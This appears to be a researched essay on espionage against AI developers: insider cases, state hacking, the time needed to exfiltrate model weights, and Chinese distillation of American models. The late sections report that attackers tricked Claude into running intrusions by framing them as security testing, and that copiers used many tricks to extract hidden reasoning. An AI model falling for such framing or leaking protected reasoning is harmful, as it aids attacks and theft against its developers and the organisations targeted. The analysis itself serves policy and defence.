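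In late November prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings, some of which might contain trade secrets. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* quotes them as saying he was meanwhile in frequent contact with "various people affiliated with the Saudi government". Yet Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* reports that only days earlier they had told the court they knew of no evidence of espionage, stolen trade secrets or work for a foreign government. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) takes a similar admission from the defence's motion, so the wording may favour him. The magistrate judge, Alex Tse, released him on a $1 million bond and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right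 now." The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

The contacts make a Saudi connection possible, but a well-connected engineer whom Saudi Arabia wanted to hire would have had them anyway. The consulate's offer is weak evidence too, since governments often help citizens in foreign jails. Saudi officials have used insiders at an American technology company before. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of spying for officials who wanted to identify the government's critics. His case shows that the Saudi state has been willing to use insiders, but it isn't evidence of what Alfozan did.

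If the allegations are true, the operation sought a different kind of secret from the one Ding took. Recorded meetings would reveal a company's plans, partners and progress more readily than its technical methods. A competitor, an investor or a government trying to negotiate with OpenAI would find the recordings useful.

### China's limits on travel

The Chinese government also worries about losing secrets. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information about Chinese progress, or that the US government might have an executive detained and use the case in negotiations, as they believed it had done with Meng Wanzhou of Huawei, whom Canada arrested in 2018. People who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand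 and say on their return whom they had met. The Information reported soon afterwards that some employees of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, could not travel abroad freely and that its parent company was holding their passports.

Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and the rules may have been looser in practice than they sound. The concern behind the rules is reasonable. In May 2025 the CIA released Mandarin videos aimed at recruiting Chinese officials, and a conference abroad is a convenient place to approach a researcher. Travel limits make it harder for foreign intelligence agencies to recruit researchers and for researchers to accept jobs abroad. They also cut Chinese researchers off from informal conversations with foreign colleagues, and may discourage those already abroad from coming home.

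### What vetting and compartments cost

American companies cannot hold their employees' passports, so they have to rely on vetting people before and after hiring them, and on limiting what each person can see (compartments). The case for vetting is that a few insiders can do enormous damage. A company that asks about undisclosed employers, foreign payments and unexplained travel might find someone like Ding earlier. But companies have no equivalent of a government security clearance and cannot search intelligence files for a candidate's name.

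The first argument against screening employees for spies is that it can flag far more innocent people than spies. Consider a hypothetical company with 10,000 employees, five of whom are spies. Its screening catches 80 percent of spies and wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else. It will therefore flag four spies and about 200 innocent people, so about 98 percent of those flagged will be innocent. If the company dismisses everyone flagged, it will lose about 200 innocent employees and still employ one spy.

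In practice suspicion tends to follow nationality, and American AI depends heavily on foreigners. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers who published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among the top researchers working at American institutions, 38 percent had taken their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. A policy that drove out even a small part of the Chinese group could harm the country more than most thefts, particularly if those people went to work for Chinese laboratories. The United States lost the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen in this way. It accused him of communist sympathies in 1950, held him under partial house arrest for five years and then deported him to China, where he led the missile programme.

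A more recent example is the China Initiative, the Justice Department's campaign against Chinese economic espionage from 2018 to 2022. Several prosecutions of academics collapsed, including that of Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities for a study published in 2023. About 42 percent said they were afraid to conduct research, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. People with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer, and many who think about leaving stay, but these figures are still high for a group that American science relies on.

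Nationality is a poor guide to risk. Fuchs was a refugee, but Hall and Greenglass were both born in New York. Alfozan had lived in the United States for 15 years and held a green card. American export controls treat showing restricted technology to a foreign employee as an export to that person's country, but they exempt permanent residents like him. Defenders of closer checks on foreigners can answer that a state can put more pressure on people with relatives living there, and that both men charged in the Google and OpenAI cases were foreign nationals. Two cases are too few to prove much, especially if investigators look harder at foreigners.

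Compartments avoid much of this problem because they apply to everyone. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had restricted some projects to employees on an approved list, who could not discuss the work with colleagues outside it. But compartments also leave fewer people able to spot a mistake or contribute an idea. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that during the Manhattan Project, workers at Oak Ridge stored uranium solutions in dangerously large quantities because nobody had told them what the material was for. The army had to relax its secrecy to prevent an accidental chain reaction. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer insisted on open discussion among the scientists because he thought building the bomb required it, but this openness also helped Fuchs and Hall spy. AI companies face a similar choice about their safety work, since researchers who cannot see how a colleague trained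 a model are less likely to notice its flaws.

Some precautions are much less burdensome. Google could have checked for large data transfers to personal accounts without considering employees' birthplaces, and a locked door might have kept Alfozan out of a room he wasn't authorized to use. Such measures don't stop an employee from sharing what he remembers, and a determined insider with the right permissions can get around many of them. Intensive vetting is easier to justify for the small number of people who could copy a frontier model's weights than for a whole research staff.

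## Hacking to copy secrets

A spy service may need months to recruit an insider, who then risks arrest. Hackers can try hundreds of organisations from an office in their own country, where the victim's police cannot reach them. Some operations use both methods. In the best-known theft of airliner technology, two employees allegedly helped the hackers get in.

### How an intrusion runs

An intruder may get in through a password that an employee gives up in reply to a convincing email, a software flaw that the owner hasn't repaired, or a supplier with weaker security. The first computer he reaches rarely holds anything valuable, so he spreads through the network and gains wider permissions until he finds the machines that do. He collects files slowly enough to pass for ordinary work, then sends the copies out, usually through computers in other countries to hide their destination. This last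 step is risky because a large transfer can set off an alarm.

To identify an attacker, investigators compare the malicious software, servers, working hours and choice of targets with earlier cases. These clues make a suspect more or less likely, and a careful attacker can imitate someone else's habits. The firmest public attributions are based on a confession, an intercepted message or a leaked document. The motive can also be uncertain. American officials believe that Chinese hackers who break into power grids keep their access so that they can cause disruption later.

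### Engines and fighter jets

In December 2009 the Chinese state aircraft maker COMAC chose the LEAP-1C engine, made jointly by General Electric and the French company Safran, for its new airliner, the C919. An American indictment unsealed in October 2018 described a series of intrusions at Western aerospace companies from January 2010 to May 2015. It charged ten people, including two officers of the Jiangsu provincial branch of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service. Prosecutors alleged that the hackers wanted data on a Franco-American airliner engine while a Chinese state company was trying to build a comparable one.

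The two alleged insiders worked at the French manufacturer's office in Suzhou. According to the indictment, one infected a company computer with malware that an MSS officer had supplied. The other ran the office's computer security and warned the MSS when police alerted the company to the infection.

The indictment did not name the C919. CrowdStrike, an American security firm, linked the hacking to the plane in 2019 after comparing the hacked companies with the plane's foreign suppliers. None of the ten defendants has stood trial, but an American jury convicted another officer from the same MSS branch, Xu Yanjun, in 2021. He had tried to obtain General Electric's fan-blade technology by inviting its engineers to China. His conviction makes the hacking charges more believable because it shows that the branch was after the same technology. Public documents describe the break-ins in more detail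 than the stolen files, so outsiders can't tell how much engine data reached Chinese designers. The C919 entered service in 2023 with the Western engine.

The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2009 that intruders had copied several terabytes of data on the design and electronics of the F-35, an American stealth fighter. Lockheed Martin, which builds the plane, said it knew of no loss of classified information. In 2015 Der Spiegel published NSA slides that the former contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. The slides attributed the theft to China and listed details of the F-35's radar and engine among the losses. The NSA estimated that the wider group of Chinese intrusions had taken 50 terabytes in all.

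A guilty plea in 2016 supplied better evidence. Su Bin, a Chinese aviation businessman living in Canada, admitted that he had worked with two hackers in China between 2008 and 2014 to steal data on American military aircraft, including the F-35. He told them which people and companies to target, picked out the useful files from long lists, and translated them. In a report that the FBI obtained, the hackers claimed to have taken 630,000 files on the C-17 transport plane, about 65 gigabytes, for 2.7 million yuan (roughly $400,000). They put the plane's development cost at $3.4 billion. Hackers have reason to exaggerate when they report to their superiors, but the operation would have been cheap even at ten times that price. Su's plea does not prove that his group carried out the theft reported in 2009.

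In 2016 someone stole about 30 gigabytes of restricted data, some of it on the F-35, from a small Australian subcontractor. The Australian government said it did not know whether a state was responsible. Small suppliers are attractive targets because they hold part of a large project's secrets without a large company's defences. AI developers are exposed in the same way through the cloud companies and contractors they depend on.

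### The NSA inside Huawei, and China's accusations

The best-documented American intrusion into a technology company was against Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. The New York Times and Der Spiegel described it in March 2014 from NSA documents that Snowden had leaked. The NSA had entered the servers at Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen and copied the source code of some products, a list of 1,400 customers and a large store of email. It also monitored the communications of senior executives.

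The NSA wanted to know whether Huawei worked for the Chinese military, and to understand the company's equipment well enough to spy on the countries and organisations that bought it. The published documents do not establish whether it found a military link, but they are the agency's own records and so prove that it carried out the operation. Few accusations against China are supported by such direct evidence.

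American officials replied that the United States does not steal trade secrets to help American companies. The Huawei documents do not contradict this. Whether source code is taken for surveillance or for commercial gain matters less to the victim, since a competitor would want the same code.

The Chinese government has made many accusations of its own. In 2022 its national virus-response centre and the security company Qihoo 360 accused the NSA of taking more than 140 gigabytes of data from Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does aerospace and defence research. They cited the hacking tools used and activity that followed American office hours and stopped on American holidays. Earlier leaks had made several of those tools public, so others could have copied them, which weakens them as evidence. The university was still an obvious target for the NSA.

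In December 2024 another Chinese agency said American intelligence had stolen commercial secrets from a materials-research institute and from a company working on energy and digital technology. If true, this casts doubt on the American claim never to steal for commercial advantage, though the agency offered no evidence that any American company received the material. In October 2025 the MSS accused the NSA of hacking the centre that keeps China's official time. The Chinese authorities rarely let independent investigators examine the affected computers. Western governments also withhold much of their evidence, but private security firms in several countries can often check part of those governments' claims.

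### The test of the 2015 pledge

On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced a pledge that neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal commercial secrets. The US government had been considering sanctions against Chinese companies in the weeks before. The pledge is the best available test of whether an agreement can restrain this kind of espionage.

The security firm FireEye counted about 60 active break-ins in February 2013 by groups it believed to be based in China, and fewer than ten in May 2016. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents spoke, and most of it came too early to be a result of their talks.

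FireEye offered other explanations. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and taking tighter control of their hackers, some of whom had been working for private profit. The security firm Mandiant had exposed a Chinese military hacking unit in 2013, and American prosecutors had charged five of its officers in May 2014. The hackers may also have become harder to catch, in which case thefts fell less than discoveries did. The pledge could still have added to the decline. It covered thefts from civilian companies but not thefts of military secrets, so comparing the two would be a good way to find out, but FireEye's monthly totals combine them.

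Later indictments suggest that any restraint was brief. In 2017 prosecutors charged three employees of a Chinese security company, Boyusec, with hacking that included a theft from the navigation firm Trimble in January 2016, four months after the pledge. The indictment did not accuse the Chinese state, although outside researchers had linked Boyusec to the MSS. A December 2018 indictment alleged that two members of a group known as APT10 had worked with the MSS branch in Tianjin, and that the group had stolen from more than 45 American technology companies and government agencies, with intrusions continuing into 2018. Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, had said the month before that China was well outside the agreement.

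The evidence supports at most a short pause, under threat of sanctions, at a time when Beijing had its own reasons to rein in its hackers. A similar promise about AI would have a further weakness, because the 2015 text covers theft for commercial advantage but not espionage for national security. Both governments describe frontier AI as a matter of national security, so either could steal a model and claim to have kept its word.

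### Why weights are an unusual prize

Stolen weights are a finished product, unlike stolen plans for a fighter plane, but their value depends on how soon a better model replaces them. Unreleased models may be especially valuable. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that a thief could use them to speed up AI research or generate training data for its own models.

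The weights are also large, which gives defenders an advantage. The time needed to send a model out of a network is:

time in seconds = parameters × bytes per parameter × 8 ÷ connection speed in bits per second

A model with a trillion parameters, the individual numbers in its weights, takes up one terabyte (eight trillion bits) if each parameter is stored in one byte. Transferring the weights at 100 megabits a second, a speed that many homes have, takes about 22 hours. If the developer lets only one gigabyte a day leave the machines that hold the weights, copying them takes 1,000 days.

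| What the thief takes | Size | At 100 megabits a second | At one gigabyte a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter | 1,000 GB | 22 hours | 1,000 days |
| The same model compressed to half a byte per parameter | 500 GB | 11 hours | 500 days |
| The C-17 files | 65 GB | 87 minutes | 65 days |
| An invented archive of training code | 0.1 GB | 8 seconds | A tenth of one day's allowance |

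A model that takes 1,000 days to steal will be obsolete by the time the last piece arrives, and the defender has that long to notice the theft. The limit does not protect the training methods, which fit into a small file, or stop an insider from carrying data out on a storage drive.

A developer that sells access to its model can't apply such a limit to all its traffic. If the model gives a billion answers a day at two kilobytes each, the answers alone total two terabytes, twice the size of the weights in the example. The developer therefore has to separate the channel for answers from every other route out and make sure that channel can carry nothing else.

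### How well the laboratories are protected

RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), led by Sella Nevo, gave the industry a scale for measuring its defences. Each of its five security levels describes a system that could probably stop a certain class of attacker:

1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers who take easy opportunities.
3. Criminal syndicates and insiders.
4. Ordinary operations by the most capable state agencies, with budgets of up to about $10 million.
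5. The operations to which those agencies give top priority, with budgets of up to about $1 billion.

In 2024 RAND judged that no developer could yet reach security level five, and that doing so would take years of work and help from national security agencies. A state that badly wanted a particular model would mount the kind of attack that level five is meant to withstand.

The companies set lower targets in their own documents. Anthropic introduced stronger protections for a new model in May 2025, including a limit on outbound traffic that makes the weights harder to steal because the files are so large. Its policy at the time aimed to stop criminals, corporate spies and most insiders, but expressly excluded state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 recommended RAND's security level two for models that could give serious help with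 cyberattacks, and level four for models that could fully automate AI research. These recommendations do not show which level Google DeepMind has reached.

*AI Security Priorities* shows the situation in early 2026. Researchers at RAND, the security company Irregular and other organisations compiled this agenda from interviews and a workshop with 14 participants, and ranked protections by importance. Confidential computing, which shields weights inside the chip even while the model is running, came fourth. A tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights, which the agenda describes as still to be designed and built, came eighth. Methods for auditing AI companies' security came seventh, so outsiders had no settled way to check a company's claims. Irregular sells security assessments and would profit from more auditing, a conflict the agenda discloses. Nevo is one of the agenda's senior authors,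 so it is not an independent check on RAND's earlier report. Even so, no public evidence from late 2026 shows that any developer has reached level five.

### What hackers have done to AI companies so far

In early 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of the company's technology from employees' discussions. The New York Times revealed the breach more than a year later, in July 2024, and reported that the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI had told its staff and board, but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a government. No public evidence contradicts that belief.

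A suspected state operation followed in 2024. ITPro's *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials* reports that the security firm Proofpoint found a China-linked group, UNK_SweetSpecter, sending deceptive emails to people who worked on generative AI in universities, government and companies, including OpenAI employees. OpenAI said its defences blocked the emails to its staff.

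In *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026), Proofpoint described a newer campaign by a group it calls TA419. In February 2026 the group posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked an analyst at an American think tank for comments on the military use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In July it posed as Lynne Parker, a former senior White House science official, and then as the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (2026), the July emails invited specialists to join a made-up advisory committee or contribute to a Senate report on AI export controls. Anyone who replied received a link to a fake login page.

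Proofpoint attributed the campaign to a Chinese group based on its software, servers and choice of targets, according to *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026), a Reuters story that ChinaTechNews.com republished. Reuters itself identified one of the targets, the former White House official Alex Engler. The Chinese embassy did not immediately comment, and Beijing has long denied conducting cyberespionage. Proofpoint has not said publicly that it can name the people behind TA419 or the agency they serve, so this attribution is weaker than the one in Su Bin's case.

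The emails of policy specialists may reveal which chips Washington plans to restrict and how officials judge Chinese progress, but they don't contain model weights. ITPro quotes Mark Kelly, an analyst at Proofpoint, as calling the AI targets an "extension" of the group's usual work. Since at least April 2025, that work has covered defence, energy and foreign policy in the United States and Japan. This is ordinary political espionage with AI added as a subject, and states are likely to continue it regardless of how secure the laboratories are.

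Google's reports suggest that hackers' interest in AI technology itself grew during 2026. In February, Google had not seen direct attacks on frontier models by the kind of hacking groups that states run. By September, its threat-intelligence group was describing thefts of AI research and models in the second quarter of the year (*GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, 2026). One attacker, a Chinese state group that Google calls UNC6508, sought proprietary AI research in North America. Google had already traced the group's attacks on North American research organisations back to 2023, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that the targets went beyond AI laboratories.

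Criminals have stolen AI models. ITmedia's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている* describes two of Google's cases. In one, extortionists took proprietary AI models and pharmaceutical research from a healthcare organisation and threatened to publish them. In the other, attackers took source code and model scripts from a company that generates media with AI. Neither victim was a frontier developer, but the cases matter because a state agency can usually do what a criminal gang can.

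No state is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights, but weights have leaked in other ways. In 2023, someone posted Meta's LLaMA model online within days of Meta sharing it with approved researchers.

The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice, and a company that discovers a theft may keep it quiet, as OpenAI did. A thief can also run the model on his own machines without revealing that he has it. But there is some evidence against theft by Chinese companies. American agencies accuse them of copying American models on an enormous scale through the models' public services, as CNN reported in September 2026, and Beijing rejects the charge. Companies that already had the weights would have much less reason to do this. An intelligence agency might, however, hold stolen weights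 without sharing them with any company.

### Intrusions run by AI

Attacking many targets at once used to take many skilled hackers. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude that September to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers had tricked the model into treating the work as legitimate security testing, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while human operators made a handful of decisions in each operation, such as whether to steal data.

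If people do only 10 to 20 percent of the work, the same team can run five to ten times as many operations. That is probably an upper limit, because people had to check Claude's results. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a secret discovery. Anthropic published few technical details that outsiders could test, and some security researchers doubted that the campaign was as novel as the company claimed. An AI company gains attention from such a story, but it also has to admit that a foreign state misused its product.

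More recent cases make the general claim easier to believe. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a July 2026 attack on Taiwan's government that the Israeli firm Dream investigated. Over four days, up to eight AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks by themselves) mapped 21 government systems, got into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an intrusion by AI agents. Lee also cites the Taiwanese firm TeamT5, which found that Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled their volume of attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models, though this figure does not measure how many thefts succeeded.

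Lower costs matter most for targets that were previously not worth a skilled person's time. A state could search every small contractor that works for an AI laboratory, rather than only the two or three most promising. AI could also sort stolen files, which the F-35 hackers needed Su Bin to do. The effect on level-five targets is less clear, because agencies were already willing to spend heavily on those and defenders can use AI to find and repair flaws.

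AI can make attribution easier or harder, depending on whose model the attacker uses. GTG-1002 ran its campaign through Anthropic's service, so the company could watch the accounts, close them and attribute the work to a Chinese state-sponsored group with what it called high confidence. Anthropic's later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers further operations that the company disrupted up to August 2026. Anthropic shared intelligence on some of them with the authorities. An attacker who runs an open model on their own computers leaves no such record with an American company. According to eSecurity Planet, suspected operators of UNC6508 installed an open model inside their victims' cloud accounts, using computing power that the victims paid for.

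Lee argues that the spread of Chinese models will therefore make Chinese hackers harder to identify and punish. He is right that investigators lose a source of evidence. Dream could not establish which model was used in the attack on Taiwan, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that specialists warn against judging China's general capabilities from single incidents. But the model is only one clue among several, since AI-run operations still need servers, money and customers, which can also provide evidence. In August 2026 the American authorities seized the domains behind two hacking platforms that a Chinese contractor had built and used since 2018. They also named the company the contractor worked for and that company's clients, which included the MSS and the army.

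Investigators will learn less from an attacker's skill than they used to. They have often treated a large and sophisticated campaign as a sign that a state was behind it. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI is giving weaker groups some of the reach that states have. Investigators may soon mistake a gang that steals a model for an intelligence agency, and agencies can more easily disguise their own thefts as the work of criminals.

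*AI Security Priorities* says the United States can usually work out privately who carried out a major intrusion but has more trouble proving it in public. The experts behind the agenda ranked a national deterrence strategy first in importance because the United States has not declared what it would do if a state stole or sabotaged a frontier model. They suggest preparing sanctions and diplomatic penalties in advance and keeping most of the details secret. The policy would have to work even when the accused government denies everything, as China and the United States both usually do. *AI Security Priorities* also acknowledges that publicly naming AI systems as strategic assets could show an adversary which targets are valuable and poorly protected.

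## Copying a model through its public service

A company that sells access to an AI model has to send answers to its customers, and the customers can keep them. A rival can use those answers to acquire some of the model's abilities without hacking a server or bribing an employee. This practice is called distillation, and in 2026 it became one of the main subjects of dispute between the United States and China over AI.

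### How distillation works

The developer of the weaker model, which researchers call the student, sends the stronger model, the teacher, questions that exercise the ability it wants to copy, such as programming tasks. It saves the replies, discards the wrong or useless ones, and trains the student on the rest. The student assigns a probability p to each word of a saved reply, given the question and the words before it. Training adjusts the student's weights to lower the total of −log p over the reply, which makes the student more likely to write what the teacher wrote. With enough varied examples, the student also answers new questions in a similar way.

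The number of examples can be small. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times, describes a November 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

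Replies are more useful to a copier if they include the teacher's step-by-step reasoning. Developers often hide or shorten this reasoning, so copiers look for ways to obtain it. According to Anthropic, one laboratory sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different trick for extracting its reasoning, and then used the few that worked on a larger scale. A copier can also use the teacher to mark the student's work. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an American industry body, describes copiers asking a model to explain its whole grading method instead of just giving a score.

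In a 2025 paper, DeepSeek reported how much a smaller model gained from copying R1, its reasoning model. It trained a Qwen model on 800,000 examples produced mostly with R1, and that model scored 72.6 percent on a mathematics competition. The same base model scored 47.0 percent when it learned by trial and error without R1's answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), by Gudibande and colleagues, had found less benefit. Models trained to imitate ChatGPT picked up its confident style but improved little on tasks that the examples did not cover. DeepSeek's result may be better because reasoning is more useful to copy than finished answers, and because the Qwen model was stronger to begin with.

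The copier does not get the teacher's weights, its code or the methods used to build it, and still needs chips to train the student. The copier also depends on the teacher's owner for the next advance, as the Shanghai researchers warned. The teacher's safeguards do not carry over either. Anthropic says its research found that a distilled model can become more useful for biological weapons or hacking even when the copied answers hardly mention those subjects. The company published no figures for this and has a commercial interest in making rival models look dangerous.

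### The Soviet copy of the B-29

Engineers copied foreign products long before they could copy a model's answers. In 1944 three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it interned the crews and kept the planes. Stalin ordered Andrei Tupolev's design bureau to copy them. The bureau took one plane apart, kept another for reference and flew the third. American sheet metal came in thicknesses, set in fractions of an inch, that Soviet mills did not produce, so the engineers had to work out new thicknesses for many parts. They used Soviet engines and guns.

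The copy, the Tu-4, first flew in 1947 and entered service in 1949. Soviet factories built more than 800. The B-29 was by then vulnerable to jet fighters, as the Korean War soon showed, but the copy was still good enough for the job that mattered most to Moscow, which was delivering atomic bombs. In 1951 a Tu-4 dropped the first Soviet atomic bomb to be released from an aircraft.

Tupolev could measure every part of the B-29, while a distiller can query a model repeatedly but sees only its outputs. But Tupolev had to wait years for results, and a distiller can switch to a newer model almost at once. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) claims that when the company released a new Claude model, the Chinese developer MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

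### What Anthropic has reported

Anthropic made that claim in February 2026, when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its reply) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers that run thousands of accounts and replace each one that Anthropic bans. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. Some of the details attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

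The later figures are much larger:

| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
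| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure | |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, but not all of these were copied as training material. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as their own models' work. Moonshot kept at least some of these exchanges for training, but others may only have served a customer. Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary engineering work, and most of Zhipu's requests were to clean up material Zhipu had already collected.

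Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for tighter export controls, and outsiders cannot inspect its logs. Its general claim is still plausible, because OpenAI and Google have made similar accusations and Reuters found Chinese papers and company documents that openly describe training on American models' answers. Those documents show that the practice is common in China, but they don't show that anyone used fake accounts or stolen credentials on the scale Anthropic alleges.

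By forwarding requests, Chinese companies sent their customers' secrets to an American one. According to Anthropic, a user who probably worked with the Chinese army asked Moonshot's Kimi model to analyse surveillance footage of one person from cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military facilities, and Moonshot passed the request to Claude. Anthropic also says DeepSeek passed on working credentials for a Russian government database. If this is true, Beijing has its own security reason to stop at least this part of the trade.

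### The advisory of September 2026

The American government made its own case on 8 September in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). CISA is responsible for protecting American networks. The three agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, since at least late 2024. They called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and said the companies had done it "likely with Chinese government awareness".

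A government can know what its companies are doing without having ordered or paid for it. The Reuters investigation found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for industry but do not tell companies to distil American models. One person told Reuters that Chinese developers had recently asked the industry regulator what separates ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection. If so, officials know about the practice, but companies acting on state orders would probably not need to ask. On the public evidence, this is commercial copying that Beijing tolerates and may welcome, rather than a state espionage operation.

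The advisory is also careless about dates. The agencies say that DeepSeek copied from twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the twelve models came out after that. These include GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September, well after mid-2025. DeepSeek kept updating V3 and R1 during 2025, so the agencies may have meant later versions. But the models released after January 2025 could not have been used to train the original R1, the release that alarmed Washington. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released for anyone to download, so it is poor evidence of theft from a closed model.

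These errors don't discredit the whole accusation. Five of the six companies also appear in Anthropic's September report. The sixth, StepFun, doesn't, so the agencies evidently had some information of their own. But the advisory is not a reliable source for which model copied what, and when.

### How much copying contributes

There seems to be no independent estimate of how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Just Security takes a middle position, arguing that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". When *Nature* published the R1 paper in 2025, DeepSeek said that it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models,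 but that its training text from the web probably included some AI-written material.

The number of exchanges alone does not show how much a company copied or how useful the copying was. Alibaba's alleged total is nearly 190 times the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment, which suggests either very broad copying or a lot of ordinary use. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic first attributed to DeepSeek could have been valuable if DeepSeek chose them well, even though the other totals are far larger.

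A better test is what happens when copying becomes harder. Anthropic strengthened its defences during 2026, and The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), another Reuters story, gives an early indication of the effect. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but delayed it, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to an unnamed source. The company then hoped to finish by the end of the year, until new American limits on renting chips abroad threatened to push the release into 2027. Moonshot may need a year or more between major releases instead of six months, but the story attributes that to a possible loss of computing power abroad, not to the safeguards.

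If this account is right, losing some access to American models' answers delayed Z.AI by weeks rather than years. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that distillation is the core of its work. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the safeguards stop only some of the copying and Z.AI had already collected a great many answers. In the same month, the company released GLM-5.4, which was built on an existing model, and claimed that it matched much larger ones.

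### China's reply and the threat of sanctions

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusation a "deliberate attack" on China's AI industry, CNN reported. According to Reuters, Chinese officials had told their American counterparts in Chengdu in July that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property but promised nothing concrete.

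They are right that distillation is standard. American developers routinely distil their own models into versions that are cheaper to run. American companies also learn from Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data. The article adds that American developers trained on pirated books and scraped articles. But Moonshot gives Kimi's weights away, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competitors. The Chinese reply also does not address the alleged fake identities, stolen credit cards and stolen access keys, which would be fraud whatever the purpose.

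Whether the copying itself is illegal is less clear. Reuters says distillation is not illegal. According to 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, a White House memorandum described existing American laws on computer fraud and trade secrets as inadequate against it. By late July the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill that would provide for sanctions and a public list of offenders. Critics object that the bill relies on breaches of terms of service, which are private contracts that companies can change whenever they like. They also say it would let the government list a company on an AI developer's word, and they want a public summary of the evidence in each case. The mistakes in the September advisory support the demand for a public summary.

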